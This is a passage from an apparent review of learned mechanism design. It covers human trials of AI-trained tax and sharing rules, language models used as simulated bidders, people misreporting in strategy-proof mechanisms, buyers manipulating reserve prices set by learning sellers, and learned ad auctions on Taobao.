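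The adversary also needs limits. If it can choose bidders who never buy, every reserve price earns zero in the worst case and training has nothing to improve. A more useful adversary maximises the simulated participant's own payoff, as RegretNet's search for misreports does, so it produces only behaviour that a self-interested person might adopt.

Testing on a held-out participant model, one not used in training, can check either method, but only if the held-out participants decide in a different way, rather than following the same rule with a different parameter. Suppose a designer trained on bidders who offer 0.8 of their value is tested on bidders who offer 0.7 or 0.6. Its zero reserve earns 0.35 and 0.30 respectively, the best possible result with those bidders. The designer passes both tests but then earns nothing from bidders who respond to the reserve.

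There is little direct evidence for these remedies in learned mechanism design. Zheng and colleagues' random early taxes expose workers to a wider range of rules, but do not widen the range of workers. Both their study and Balaguer and colleagues' tested trained mechanisms on people, the most demanding held-out group. Hu and colleagues' three worker models allow nine pairings of training and test populations, but their table covers only the three in which the two populations match. Running the other six would be cheaper than a trial with paid workers, and could show beforehand which policies depend on a particular kind of worker.

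## Testing a trained mechanism on people

People are the hardest participants for a mechanism trained in simulation, because no designer chose how they make decisions. Several research teams have paid volunteers to play under learned taxes and sharing rules, and the learned rules have usually matched or beaten the standard ones. But most of these players spent less than an hour with a mechanism, so they had little time to look for loopholes.

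### Taxing online workers

For the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the house-building game. They drew on a pool of about 300 people who had already practised it. Each group of four played four five-minute episodes in random order, one with no taxes, one with a version of the US federal schedule, one with the Saez formula and one with the learned schedule. Each episode had ten 30-second tax years.

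The researchers chose the learned schedule from several that had matched or beaten the standard ones in simulation. They did not retrain it, but they changed the game. They removed trade because no trading interface proved usable. Moving and gathering no longer counted as labour, while building a house counted as 15 units instead of 10. Because people earned less than the simulated workers, the researchers divided the income thresholds by three to keep every tax bracket in use. The screen also showed players how many more houses they could profitably build that year, which probably made them act more like the rational workers in the simulation.

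| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 57 |
| Episodes | 57 | 68 |
| Episodes excluded | 6 | 8 |
| Groups | Could change between episodes | Fixed for all four episodes |
| Measure reported | Equality multiplied by productivity | Welfare weighted towards the poor |
| Result for the learned schedule | Similar to Saez, significantly better than no taxes | Significantly better than all three rivals |

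The learned schedule beat the Saez tax by 16 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity in simulation, but the two were about equal when tested on people. In the test with people, the learned schedule did clearly better only on the other measure, which weights each player's utility by the inverse of her final wealth. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they computed the Saez tax for a somewhat different objective, so this comparison favours the learned schedule.

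They excluded every episode in which the four players produced less than 1,000 coins in total, reasoning that someone had probably lost the connection or stopped playing. This is risky in a trial of taxes because taxes affect productivity. If a tax schedule discouraged players so much that they stopped building, its worst episodes would disappear from the results.

Unlike the simulated workers, some players also used their houses, which others can't walk through, to block people from reaching wood and stone or trap them in corners. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the players couldn't trade, whereas the simulated workers could profit from trading with their neighbours. Blocking helped make productivity vary widely between episodes, and people frequently ended with less utility than the simulated workers.

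The trial was a weak test of tax avoidance. Players earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, of which $5 was fixed, so the bonus came to about $1.57 per episode. A trick that raised a player's utility by 10 per cent would have earned her about 16 cents more per episode, and she had only five minutes under each schedule to find it. The simulated workers who learned to bunch their income into alternate years had far more practice.

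The players also did not have to approve the taxes. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that the original study's planner set rates above 50 per cent at every income and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. The gains over the Saez tax that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2021 came from simulated workers.

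### A sharing rule trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used popularity as the objective. In its game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. One player, the "head", always receives 10 coins. The other three, the "tails", all receive the same number, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a mechanism then divides it among the players.

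The researchers compared their trained mechanism with three standard rules. The strict egalitarian rule shares the fund equally, so a player can contribute nothing and still receive a full share. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, so everyone gains by contributing but the head player stays much richer. The liberal egalitarian rule pays each player in proportion to the fraction of her own coins that she contributed.

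The liberal egalitarian rule has a weakness when incomes are unequal. Suppose the head has 10 coins and each tail has 2, and the tails contribute everything.

| Head contributes | Fund after growth | Paid to the head | Paid to each tail | Head's total for the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 |

The head does best by contributing nothing, which halves what the tails receive. In the experiments, tails soon learned to contribute under this rule, but heads' contributions stayed flat.

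To train a better rule, Koster and colleagues fitted recurrent neural networks to the choices of earlier players. Each network predicted from the group's history how many coins a player would contribute next. A reinforcement-learning agent then learned to divide the fund to win these simulated players' votes. The resulting mechanism also rewards contributions relative to income, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of her coins.

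New groups of people played ten rounds under this mechanism and ten under a rival, in random order, and then voted on which should run four bonus rounds. Each mechanism's chance of running them equalled its share of the group's four votes, so no one had a reason to vote against their real preference.

| Rival | Votes for the trained mechanism |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 61% of 740 |
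| Liberal egalitarian | 55% of 1,744 |
| Mechanism trained on rational players | 57% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62% of 244 |

(The paper gives 2,508 participants for the first three contests, which seems to leave out the 776 in the strict egalitarian one.)

Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the trained mechanism won 64.5 per cent of the votes when everyone had 10 coins, but only 47.4 per cent under the most unequal incomes, which was not significantly different from an even split.

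The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. Compared with the trained mechanism, they were more reluctant to give the head a low payout and less generous to tails who contributed most of their few coins. Koster and colleagues concede that the referees had less training data than the agent but argue that a lifetime of experience with fairness made the referees strong competition. The contest covered only one income distribution, with 10 coins for the head and 4 for each tail.

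### Human data and the repeated loop

The contest with the mechanism trained on rational players is the most informative about participant models. Both mechanisms had the same design and were trained to win votes, but they differed in whether the simulated players imitated people or maximised their own earnings.

When incomes were unequal, the mechanism trained on rational players paid mainly the tail players, who held three of the four votes. Human head players soon stopped contributing, which left the tail players worse off too. The mechanism trained on human data won 350 of 588 votes in these groups, or 60 per cent. When incomes were equal, the two mechanisms behaved almost identically, and the one trained on human data won 71 of 148 votes. Training on human data therefore helped only where people departed from the rational model.

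Koster and colleagues also repeated the process of testing a mechanism on people, adding the new data to the player models and training again. In principle, this addresses the problem of a player model that is accurate only for rules people have already met, because each repetition collects data under rules closer to those the designer will use. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the difficulty as circular, since a designer needs good player models to find a good mechanism but can only collect the right data by running that mechanism.

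The evidence for repetition is weaker than the evidence for human data. An earlier version of the mechanism was tested against two of the standard rules, but the paper does not report the votes, so the gain from further rounds is unknown. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a related method, HCMD-zero, that starts from a random sharing rule. People vote between two runs of the current mechanism, the method learns from their choices, and the cycle repeats. After about seven cycles, it produced a mechanism more popular than strong rules designed by people. This shows that repetition can replace a designer's intuition about what to try first, though each cycle requires a new group of players.

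### What a vote leaves out

The simulated votes were themselves a proxy. In pilot studies, the payouts a player received from the fund, divided by her income, predicted her vote better than anything else. Koster and colleagues therefore gave each simulated player a probability of voting for mechanism A of

1 / (1 + exp(−1.4d))

where d is her total relative payout under A minus her total under B. If A pays her an extra half of one round's income over the whole game, d is 0.5 and she votes for A 67 per cent of the time.

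This formula ignores the coins she keeps. Under the liberal egalitarian rule in the example above, a head who contributes everything for ten rounds receives 64 coins from the fund, while one who contributes nothing receives none but keeps 100. Yet the formula predicts that a head who played both games would almost certainly vote for the one that left her with 64. A designer that optimised this formula hard enough could learn to extract coins that players would rather have kept. The final elections guard against this because real voters could consider all their earnings, and the trained mechanism still won.

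Even a real vote measures only which of two mechanisms a player prefers after ten rounds of each. It does not show how strong that preference is or whether it would last after a month. The vote also includes three tail players for every head player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. Their preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, lists seven further questions that players answered about the mechanisms, including which referee was fairer, more lenient or better for everyone. These answers were not part of the training objective.

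Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI". They describe the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning and argue that democracy also requires leadership, organised groups and deliberation. Their point about deliberation is the most relevant to the experiment because the players could not talk. People may change their minds when they hear one another's reasons, but the mechanism learned from preferences the players formed alone.

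Koster and colleagues had already written that they were proposing a research method, and that elected representatives would still be responsible for implementing policies. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, later accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy. They hope that language models might help people deliberate. This settles most of the dispute about the name, but nobody has yet shown that a mechanism would keep its majority support after the players had discussed it.

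### Managing a common pool

In Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, the mechanism's objective was money instead of votes. A pool starts with 200 units. Each round, the mechanism hands out some or all of it to four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool cannot exceed 200. If the mechanism hands out everything, players must return 71 per cent to refill the pool, which leaves them 57 units to share each round. If they keep too much, the pool runs out and the game ends.

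An equal rule gives everyone the same share, so a selfish player can rely on the others to refill the pool. A proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the previous round. This punishes selfishness, but a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, and so can never return anything again.

The researchers again trained the mechanism on networks that imitated people and then tested it on new players. In the first experiment, 40 groups of four played under each rule for 40 rounds.

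| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | 65% | 55% |

(The paper's wording could also mean that all four players stayed active in 55 per cent of the surviving games, but that does not give a whole number of groups.)

The learned mechanism let players keep about 150 per cent more than the proportional rule did, and shared the gains more equally. When players returned nothing, it cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Total earnings and inequality among the human players were close to what the simulations had predicted.

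The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It gives a weight of w to equal sharing and 1 − w to proportional sharing, where

w = (pool / 200)²²

When the pool holds 180 units, w is about 0.10, so the rule is almost entirely proportional. At 190 units, w is 0.32, and at 200 everyone gets the same amount. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned mechanism, with less inequality.

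Next, the researchers retrained the mechanism on data from 453 more groups and tested it against the simple rule, with 80 groups playing under each. The retrained mechanism, which was designed to maximise total earnings, earned players more, but the gains were less equal. Players said they would rather play again under the simple rule, which they also rated as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation.

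The explanations players received may account for part of this preference. The researchers told one set of players that the simple rule would share widely when the pool was full and favour those who returned most when it was low. They told the other set only that the learned mechanism aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A fairer comparison would give players an equally informative explanation of the learned mechanism, though that may be impossible for a neural network with a memory. If so, being hard to explain is a disadvantage in practice, regardless of what caused the ratings.

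In a final, longer experiment, eighty groups of four played three games in a row under either the retrained mechanism or the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every further round, so players could not plan for a known last round. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained mechanism and fell under the proportional rule.

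This is the best evidence in these trials that a learned mechanism can keep working as players gain some experience with it. If players had been learning to exploit it at the group's expense, earnings should have fallen. But the three games lasted only about 80 rounds in total, all in one sitting with the same partners. The players came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the researchers collected no demographic data. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a more complicated setting, a network in which every participant also has a local resource pool and neighbours make exchanges with each other. A human trial in this setting would need larger groups, because a player's position in the network may affect how she behaves.

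### Language models as substitutes for people

Human trials are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as participants. *LLM Economist* gives its language-model workers personas based on US census statistics, and its tax planner learns from their answers about how they would change their working hours. The study reports higher welfare than under the Saez tax, but only for simulated people. The personas vary in age, job and income, but this doesn't show that a model given a nurse's persona would respond to a tax rise as nurses do.

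Auctions allow a better check because economists have decades of laboratory data to compare with. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (2025), Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 models for less than $400. The models reproduced several well-known patterns in human bidding. They bid as cautious people do in first-price auctions, and they showed the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins and pays too much. They also bid closer to the theoretical optimum in auctions where the best strategy is easier to see. Changing the prompt's language or currency had little effect, but asking the models to consider whether another bid would earn more moved their bids much closer to the theoretical optimum.

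The simulated bidders make human-like mistakes with one prompt and are nearly rational with another, so the prompt plays the same role as the noise setting in a quantal response model. The designer has to choose the prompt, and only human data can show which choice is right.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2025), by Gao, Lee and colleagues, found that almost none of the methods they tried made language models reproduce the distribution of human choices in a simple game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20, so the choice shows how many steps ahead a player thinks. When Arad and Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012, about three-quarters of the students they tested chose 17, 18 or 19. The language models' failures to match human choices varied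 unpredictably with the language and the role in the prompt.

Depth of reasoning is especially important when testing mechanisms with simulated bidders. If the simulated bidders think one step ahead and people think three, the test will miss loopholes that people find. The test can just as easily err the other way, by flagging loopholes that people wouldn't find. More capable models may make this second error more likely, because a model that reasons better than most people imitates them less accurately.

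The agreement with old experiments is also limited evidence because language models may have learned the published results along with the rules. The classic auction studies are widely discussed in the kind of text used to train these models. A learned mechanism is new, so a model has no published results to draw on. The most relevant test would be to have language models predict human behaviour under an unfamiliar mechanism before anyone runs the human trial. Koster and colleagues' imitation networks passed a similar test when they predicted how people would play under the simple pool-sharing rule, which was absent from their training data. Language models are probably more useful for finding obvious faults cheaply, since a profitable strategy that a model finds is real whether or not most people would think of it.

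### People who lie when truth is best

Even under a mechanism with zero regret, some people lie although they gain nothing by it.

The second-price auction is the standard example. In *Independent Private Value Auctions* (1993), Kagel and Levin found that only about three in ten laboratory bids equalled the bidder's value, while about six in ten were higher. Overbidding persists partly because it rarely loses the bidder money. Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.8 and bids 0.88 against one truthful rival, whose value is uniform on [0,1]. The higher bid changes the outcome only if the rival's value falls between 0.8 and 0.88, which happens 8 per cent of the time. She then loses 0.04 on average, so overbidding costs her an average of 0.0032 per auction.

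The effect is larger for the seller. If two bidders with uniform values both overbid by 10 per cent, average revenue rises from 0.333 to 0.367. Realised revenue is higher than reported revenue, even though regret is exactly zero. In an auction of several different items, exaggerated bids could also send items to the wrong people.

People also misreport when the stakes are much higher. Many countries assign students or doctors by deferred acceptance. Each applicant ranks programmes, and a computer applies to her first choice. The programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has seen and rejects the rest, who are then considered by their next choices. An applicant loses nothing by listing an unlikely programme first, because a rejection does not hurt her chances at the next one. Truthful ranking is therefore a dominant strategy for applicants.

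In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) examined applications to graduate psychology programmes in Israel. Some programmes offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants could rank the two versions separately. The scholarship carried no conditions, so ranking the unfunded place above the funded one, or listing only the unfunded one, was almost certainly a mistake. About a fifth of the applicants whose lists allowed this check did one or the other.

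These applicants tended to be weaker. Many may have assumed that they would not get a scholarship and that asking for one was pointless or even harmful. The mistake probably did most of them little harm, for the same reason that overbidding does little harm, but an applicant who would have won the scholarship lost it. Inexperience does not fully explain such mistakes either. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave a similar task to 1,714 medical students who had recently taken part in the real match for hospital jobs in the United States, and 23 per cent misreported their preferences.

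The way a mechanism presents a choice can help people play the best strategy. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), Li compared the second-price auction with a rising-price auction in which bidders drop out when the price becomes too high. Both have the same truthful outcome, but people played the best strategy more often in the rising-price auction, where they only had to decide at each moment whether they still wanted the item at the current price.

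Learned auctions also differ in how easy it is for people to choose well. RochetNet's single bidder can pick from a price list, while bidders in an affine maximiser must report their values and cannot easily interpret the weights and boosts used to calculate their payments. People are more likely to choose well from the price list. Benchmark comparisons of learned auctions do not reflect this difference, because they all compute revenue from truthful reports.

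### Designing a human trial

A better trial than these would let players practise until their results stop improving, and would report early and late play separately. Zheng and colleagues found that people improved over repeated episodes, so a single average would depend on the mix of new and experienced players. The trial should also run over several days, because players can think between sessions and try a different approach the next time. The number of rounds should not be fixed, since people behave differently when they know the end is near.

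The payment for finding a loophole should be large enough to justify the effort of looking. Raising everyone's pay would be expensive, but a researcher can hire a separate group, show them the exact rules, let them talk, and pay a prize for the strategy that gains the most by undermining the mechanism's goal. The researcher can then tell ordinary players about the best strategies in a later session. This would test Tacchetti and colleagues' concern that a participant trained to disrupt a learned mechanism might succeed. They also warn that people who know their choices will train the next version may try to influence it. A researcher can check for this by telling half of the groups that the mechanism will be retrained on their data and comparing how the two halves play.

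The researchers should write the rules for the comparison and publish the simulated players' predictions before the trial. They should describe every mechanism to players in equal detail and decide which episodes to exclude without looking at outcomes the mechanism might affect. They should analyse the results by group because the four people who share a game influence one another. A trial needs about 760 independent votes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true vote share of 54.5 per cent with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If votes within a group of four have a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 1,220 votes, or 305 groups.

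A trial of a truthful auction should give players known values and record their bids. Researchers can then compute revenue and efficiency from the actual bids and see whether overbidding fades with practice.

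## Running a mechanism among participants who study it

Once a mechanism is in use, its participants produce the data for its next version. Advertisers see which bids win and what they cost. If a platform retrains on those bids, advertisers can influence their own future prices. In Braverman and colleagues' model, the seller profits from buyers who learn by a predictable rule. In a live market the seller also learns predictably, so buyers can profit from the seller in the same way.

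### A reserve price that learns from its buyer

A seller offers an item every day to the same buyer, whose value for it is a new draw each day from the uniform distribution on [0,1]. If her bid is at least the reserve price, she gets the item and pays the reserve. At the end of each month, the seller treats all the bids, including losing ones, as values and sets the next month's reserve to the price that would have earned the most from them.

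If she bids truthfully, the reserve is 0.5 and her average surplus is 0.125 per day. If she always bids half her value, her bids are uniform on [0,0.5] and the best reserve for them is 0.25. She still buys only when her value is at least 0.5, but she pays half as much.

| Buyer's bid | Reserve | Buyer's average surplus | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her full value | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
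| Half her value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| A tenth of her value | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.025 |
| Always 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

On any single day, truthful bidding is still her best choice. At a reserve of 0.25, she would average 0.281 by bidding her full value and 0.25 by bidding half. She gives up the difference to keep next month's reserve low. A test of regret on any one day's auction would find none, and a larger sample of bids would only make the seller more likely to set the reserve at 0.25.

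If the reserve starts at 0.5, her halved bids win nothing in the first month, so she loses 0.125 per day compared with bidding truthfully. Once the reserve falls, she gains 0.125 per day in every later month. Halving her bids is profitable if she values each month's surplus at more than half of the previous month's.

Halving her bids is also profitable only because the seller learns from her bids alone. If the seller set one reserve from the bids of 100 similar buyers, and only she halved her bids, the reserve would fall from 0.5 to about 0.495. She would save almost nothing and lose nearly all her purchases. Personalised reserves are therefore much easier to manipulate than pooled ones, although many advertisers using the same bidding software could still lower a pooled reserve together.

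### Patient buyers

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed studied this problem for online advertising in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013). They point out that a substantial share of auctions on advertising exchanges have only one bidder, and in those auctions the reserve price determines all the revenue. In their model, the seller announces a learning algorithm, and the buyer chooses the strategy that maximizes her surplus over all T rounds.

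A seller who uses an ordinary no-regret algorithm can earn very little. If the buyer refuses every price above some tiny amount, the algorithm learns to charge that amount. Its regret is low because, given the buyer's recorded responses, no fixed price would have earned more. Amin and colleagues therefore measure "strategic regret", the revenue lost compared with charging the best fixed price to a truthful buyer.

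They begin with a simple algorithm for a buyer whose value never changes. The price starts at 1, falls by a constant factor after each refusal and otherwise stays the same. Once the buyer starts accepting, she has no reason to stop, so her only decision is how long to wait. The next table shows the results of running this algorithm for 100 rounds with a buyer whose value is 0.8, cutting the price by 10 per cent after each refusal. The discount factor is the weight she gives to a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now.

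| Buyer | Refusals | Price she then pays | Seller's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 3 | 0.729 | 70.7 |
| Strategic, discount factor 0.5 | 4 | 0.656 | 63.0 |
| Strategic, discount factor 0.9 | 9 | 0.387 | 35.3 |
| Strategic, no discounting | 23 | 0.089 | 6.8 |

The sum of the buyer's discount weights, which Amin and colleagues call her horizon, determines how much the seller can lose. Over 100 rounds, the horizon is about 2 at a discount factor of 0.5, about 10 at 0.9 and 100 without discounting. With a well-chosen price cut, the seller's loss is at most proportional to the horizon times the square root of the number of rounds, so the loss per round becomes negligible if the horizon is short enough. No algorithm can do well against a buyer who does not discount. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives a version of this result in which, for some distribution of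 values, the seller loses at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon, so without discounting the loss grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are often impatient, because an advertisement for a film is worth little long after its release. This is plausible for a single campaign but less so for a large retailer that expects to advertise for years. According to *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018), if buyer and seller discount the future equally, the seller gains nothing from being able to change prices over time.

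For a buyer whose value varies, Amin and colleagues separate price trials from the sales that follow. In each phase, the seller tries every price a set number of times, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase, however the buyer responds. The buyer's decisions after the trial don't affect future prices, so she has no reason to misrepresent her value then. She can still do so during the trial, but a longer trial makes this cost her more. A platform that retrains on every bid loses this protection because any bid can affect later prices.

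*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes 2019 work by Nedelec and co-authors in which bidders learned to exploit an adapting seller without fully knowing how it updated its rules. The review treats this as data poisoning, and its open problems include designing a learning method for sellers that provably resists it.

### Auctions that depend on a learned distribution

With several bidders, competition limits how far prices can fall. Tang and Zeng (2016), in *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?*, derive this limit for Myerson's auction, which requires the seller to know each bidder's distribution of values. In their model, each buyer chooses a fake distribution and bids consistently with it, and the seller eventually accepts it as real.

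In their example, two buyers have values uniform on [0,1]. If both bid honestly, each expects a surplus of 1/12. If one buyer always bids a tiny amount, the seller concludes that the item is never worth more than that to her. Myerson's rule then favours her as a weak bidder, and she wins whenever the other buyer's value is below about 0.5. She pays almost nothing, so her expected surplus is close to 1/4, three times what she would get if she bid honestly.

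When both buyers manipulate, the outcome is less extreme. In equilibrium, each bids as if her value were uniform on [0.25, 0.5], by bidding 0.25 plus a quarter of her true value. The seller then applies Myerson's formula to that distribution and computes a virtual value of twice the bid minus 0.5. This equals half of her true value, which is what she would bid in a first-price auction.

Tang and Zeng prove that this equivalence holds in general. When buyers choose their fake distributions strategically, Myerson's auction earns the same revenue as a first-price auction. For the two uniform buyers, revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.333, the same as in a second-price auction with no reserve, so the seller gains nothing by learning the distributions.

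The model assumes that buyers can keep up a fake distribution indefinitely and find the equilibrium, which Tang and Zeng suggest they might reach by trial and error. The equilibrium also requires a buyer who values the item at 0.1 to bid 0.275, so she loses money if she wins. Real buyers may manipulate less thoroughly, so 0.333 is better read as a warning about incentives than as a forecast.

*Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (Deng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that removes the incentive to misreport by using each buyer's data only to set terms for the others. It adds an entry fee to an ordinary truthful auction and calculates each buyer's fee from her rivals' reported distributions, so she cannot lower it by changing her own report. The mechanism excludes any buyer whose expected surplus is below her fee.

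If all buyers' values come from the same unknown distribution, the fee can take their entire expected surplus. Two buyers with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 each expect a surplus of 1/6 from a second-price auction. Charging each of them 1/6 raises total revenue from 1/3 to 2/3, which is the average of the higher value. But buyers have to accept the fee before they know their values, and they will often lose money. When distributions differ, the guarantee is much weaker. For two buyers, one version guarantees only the smaller of about 2 per cent of the highest possible welfare and twice the second-price revenue. Buyers could also agree to lower one another's fees, since the mechanism protects only against lies by one buyer at a time.

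### Bids that the old reserve hides

Retraining can fail even when every bidder is honest. In many auctions, a bidder whose value is below the reserve doesn't bid, so the seller never learns what that bidder would have paid. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (Marla, Xu and Zhou, 2026) gives two distributions of values that are identical above an old reserve of 1 but have different optimal reserves, 2/3 and 1/2. The seller can't tell which distribution is correct by collecting more bids at the old reserve.

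A seller that sees only bids at or above its reserve can turn a temporary error into a permanent one. Suppose the best reserve is 0.5, but an unusual month of bids leads the seller to choose 0.6. It then sees only bids of at least 0.6. If it considers only prices within that range, it can keep or raise the reserve but never lower it. If demand later weakens and the buyer's value becomes uniform on [0,0.8], the best reserve is 0.4, which would earn 0.20. At 0.6 the seller earns 0.15 and sees only that fewer buyers are bidding.

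Marla and colleagues show how to choose a lower reserve without new data. They assume a non-decreasing hazard rate, meaning that each rise in price drives away at least as large a share of the remaining buyers as the rise before it. Under this assumption, the visible bids sometimes identify the best reserve. When they don't, the safest choice depends on the share of bidders who stayed out and the hazard rate just above the old reserve.

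In the original example, with values uniform on [0,1], 40 per cent of buyers remain at a price of 0.6. Raising the price by 0.01 loses one percentage point, or 2.5 per cent of those who remain, so the hazard rate is 2.5. The safest reserve lies strictly between 0.4, the reciprocal of the hazard rate, and the old reserve. The true optimum, 0.5, is also in this range, but the seller cannot know exactly where. In such cases, keeping the old reserve is always worse than the safest choice. In tests on eBay bids, reusing the opening price lost up to 54 per cent of the optimal revenue.

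A seller could instead offer lower reserves occasionally and see who bids, but strategic buyers have the most reason to lie when they know the seller is experimenting. A platform can reduce this problem by testing lower prices on many buyers at once and using each buyer's responses only to set prices for others.

### When poor incentives spoil the data

In a second-price auction, bidders do best within each round by bidding their true value, even if the reserve price is badly chosen. Payments for work don't have this guarantee. If a platform pays people to label images and gets the incentives wrong, they may start guessing, and the platform then uses those guesses as data when it tries to correct the payments.

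*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that starts with payments large enough to make honest effort worthwhile under every plausible account of the workers' beliefs. As reports accumulate, the mechanism rules out some of these accounts and can lower the payments. Workers remain truthful with high probability, and the extra cost per round goes to zero. But the proof assumes that workers care only about their current payment. A worker who wants to keep future payments high might see an advantage in making the platform's estimates look uncertain.

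*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) similarly assumes, for settings such as electricity pricing, that each participant immediately does whatever is best for them under the current payment. The planner alternates between random payments, which reveal how participants respond, and payments based on what it has learned.

A simple case shows how much this assumption matters. If reducing electricity use by x units costs a household x²/2, the household will cut p units when paid p per unit. A planner who wants a cut of one unit learns to pay 1 per unit, and the household makes a profit of 0.5. If the household responds as though its costs were x², it cuts only half as much at each price. The planner then learns to pay 2 per unit, and the household's profit triples to 1.5.

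Participants can also influence what a platform learns about their rivals. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) considers a platform that gives new advertisers a high initial score, which increases competition and raises the price established advertisers pay. A patient established advertiser can bid less for a while and let the newcomer win. If few people click on the newcomer's advertisements, its score falls, and so does the price of beating it. The paper assumes in its main model that bidders do not do this, and cites supporting evidence from its own data.

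### Learned auctions on Taobao

The two clearest examples of learned auctions in commercial use come from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Both start from the generalised second-price auction (GSP), which ranks advertisements by bid multiplied by predicted click rate and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

*Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising* (2020) replaces the ranking formula with a neural network that multiplies each bid by a factor that depends on the advertisement, the user and the bid itself. The network is trained by reinforcement learning to improve a weighted mix of revenue, clicks and sales. On Taobao, it served tens of thousands of requests per second and was scheduled to be updated every 15 minutes.

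Finding the exact minimum bid would take too long, so Deep GSP calculates prices as if the factor did not depend on the bid. This can give advertisers a reason to bid less. In the paper's illustration, which uses a simple formula in place of the network, an advertiser who bids 10 takes the top position and pays 9.54 per click. She could have kept the position with a bid of about 8.9 and paid about that much, saving 7 per cent. The formula probably exaggerates the problem, since the trained network's factor was not very sensitive to the bid. In offline tests, average payments were within about 1 per cent of the exact ones.

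*Neural Auction* (2021) describes a successor, Deep Neural Auction, whose structure guarantees that a higher bid raises an advertiser's score and allows an exact price calculation. Its remaining weakness is that some of the network's other inputs may depend on bids. The developers observed that this effect was small in Taobao's data and left a strictly truthful design for future work.

They measured the remaining incentive to misreport by changing logged bids and recording how much an advertiser could gain in position or save in payment. Their measure assumes that advertisers want the best position they can get below a maximum price, and care about paying less only when the position is the same. Under that assumption, GSP itself gives them no such incentive.

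Under GSP, an advertiser who wants the highest profit can gain a lot by misreporting her value. Suppose the top position brings 200 clicks and the next one 150, she values a click at 10, her two rivals bid 8 and 2, and all three have the same predicted click rate. If she bids truthfully, she wins the top position at 8 per click and earns 400. If she bids 5, she wins the second position at 2 per click and earns 1,200. The Taobao measure would record no gain, because she has moved to a worse position. Its results are therefore informative only if the developers have described advertisers' aims correctly.

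Both teams trained on auctions from 4 July 2020 and tested on those from 5 July, when advertisers were bidding under GSP. These tests cannot show how advertisers would respond to the new rules. Live trials can, but a short trial may end before advertisers have adjusted. An early gain could also come from better predictions of clicks and sales. Many of Taobao's advertisers use automated bidding that responds to the state of their campaigns, so some adjustment could happen quickly without anyone deciding to study the auction.

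### Other evidence from live markets

Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz's experiment at Yahoo is the best-known evidence in favour of setting reserves from past bids. The method estimated bidders' values statistically and then used auction theory to set the reserves, so the mechanism was only partly learned. As Marla and colleagues note, reserves learned this way increased revenue from search advertising. Because this was an experiment, a general rise in demand is unlikely to explain the increase. But the bids were made before advertisers could know that those bids would determine the new reserves, so the experiment did not test what happens when advertisers expect each month's bids to set the next month's reserves.

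Amin and colleagues cite earlier research that found strategic bidding in search auctions that reduced revenue. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, much evidence shows that regular bidders in frequent advertising auctions do not play the equilibrium of a single auction. These bidders may be manipulating a learned reserve price, but slow learning, budgets or crude bidding software could also explain their behavior.

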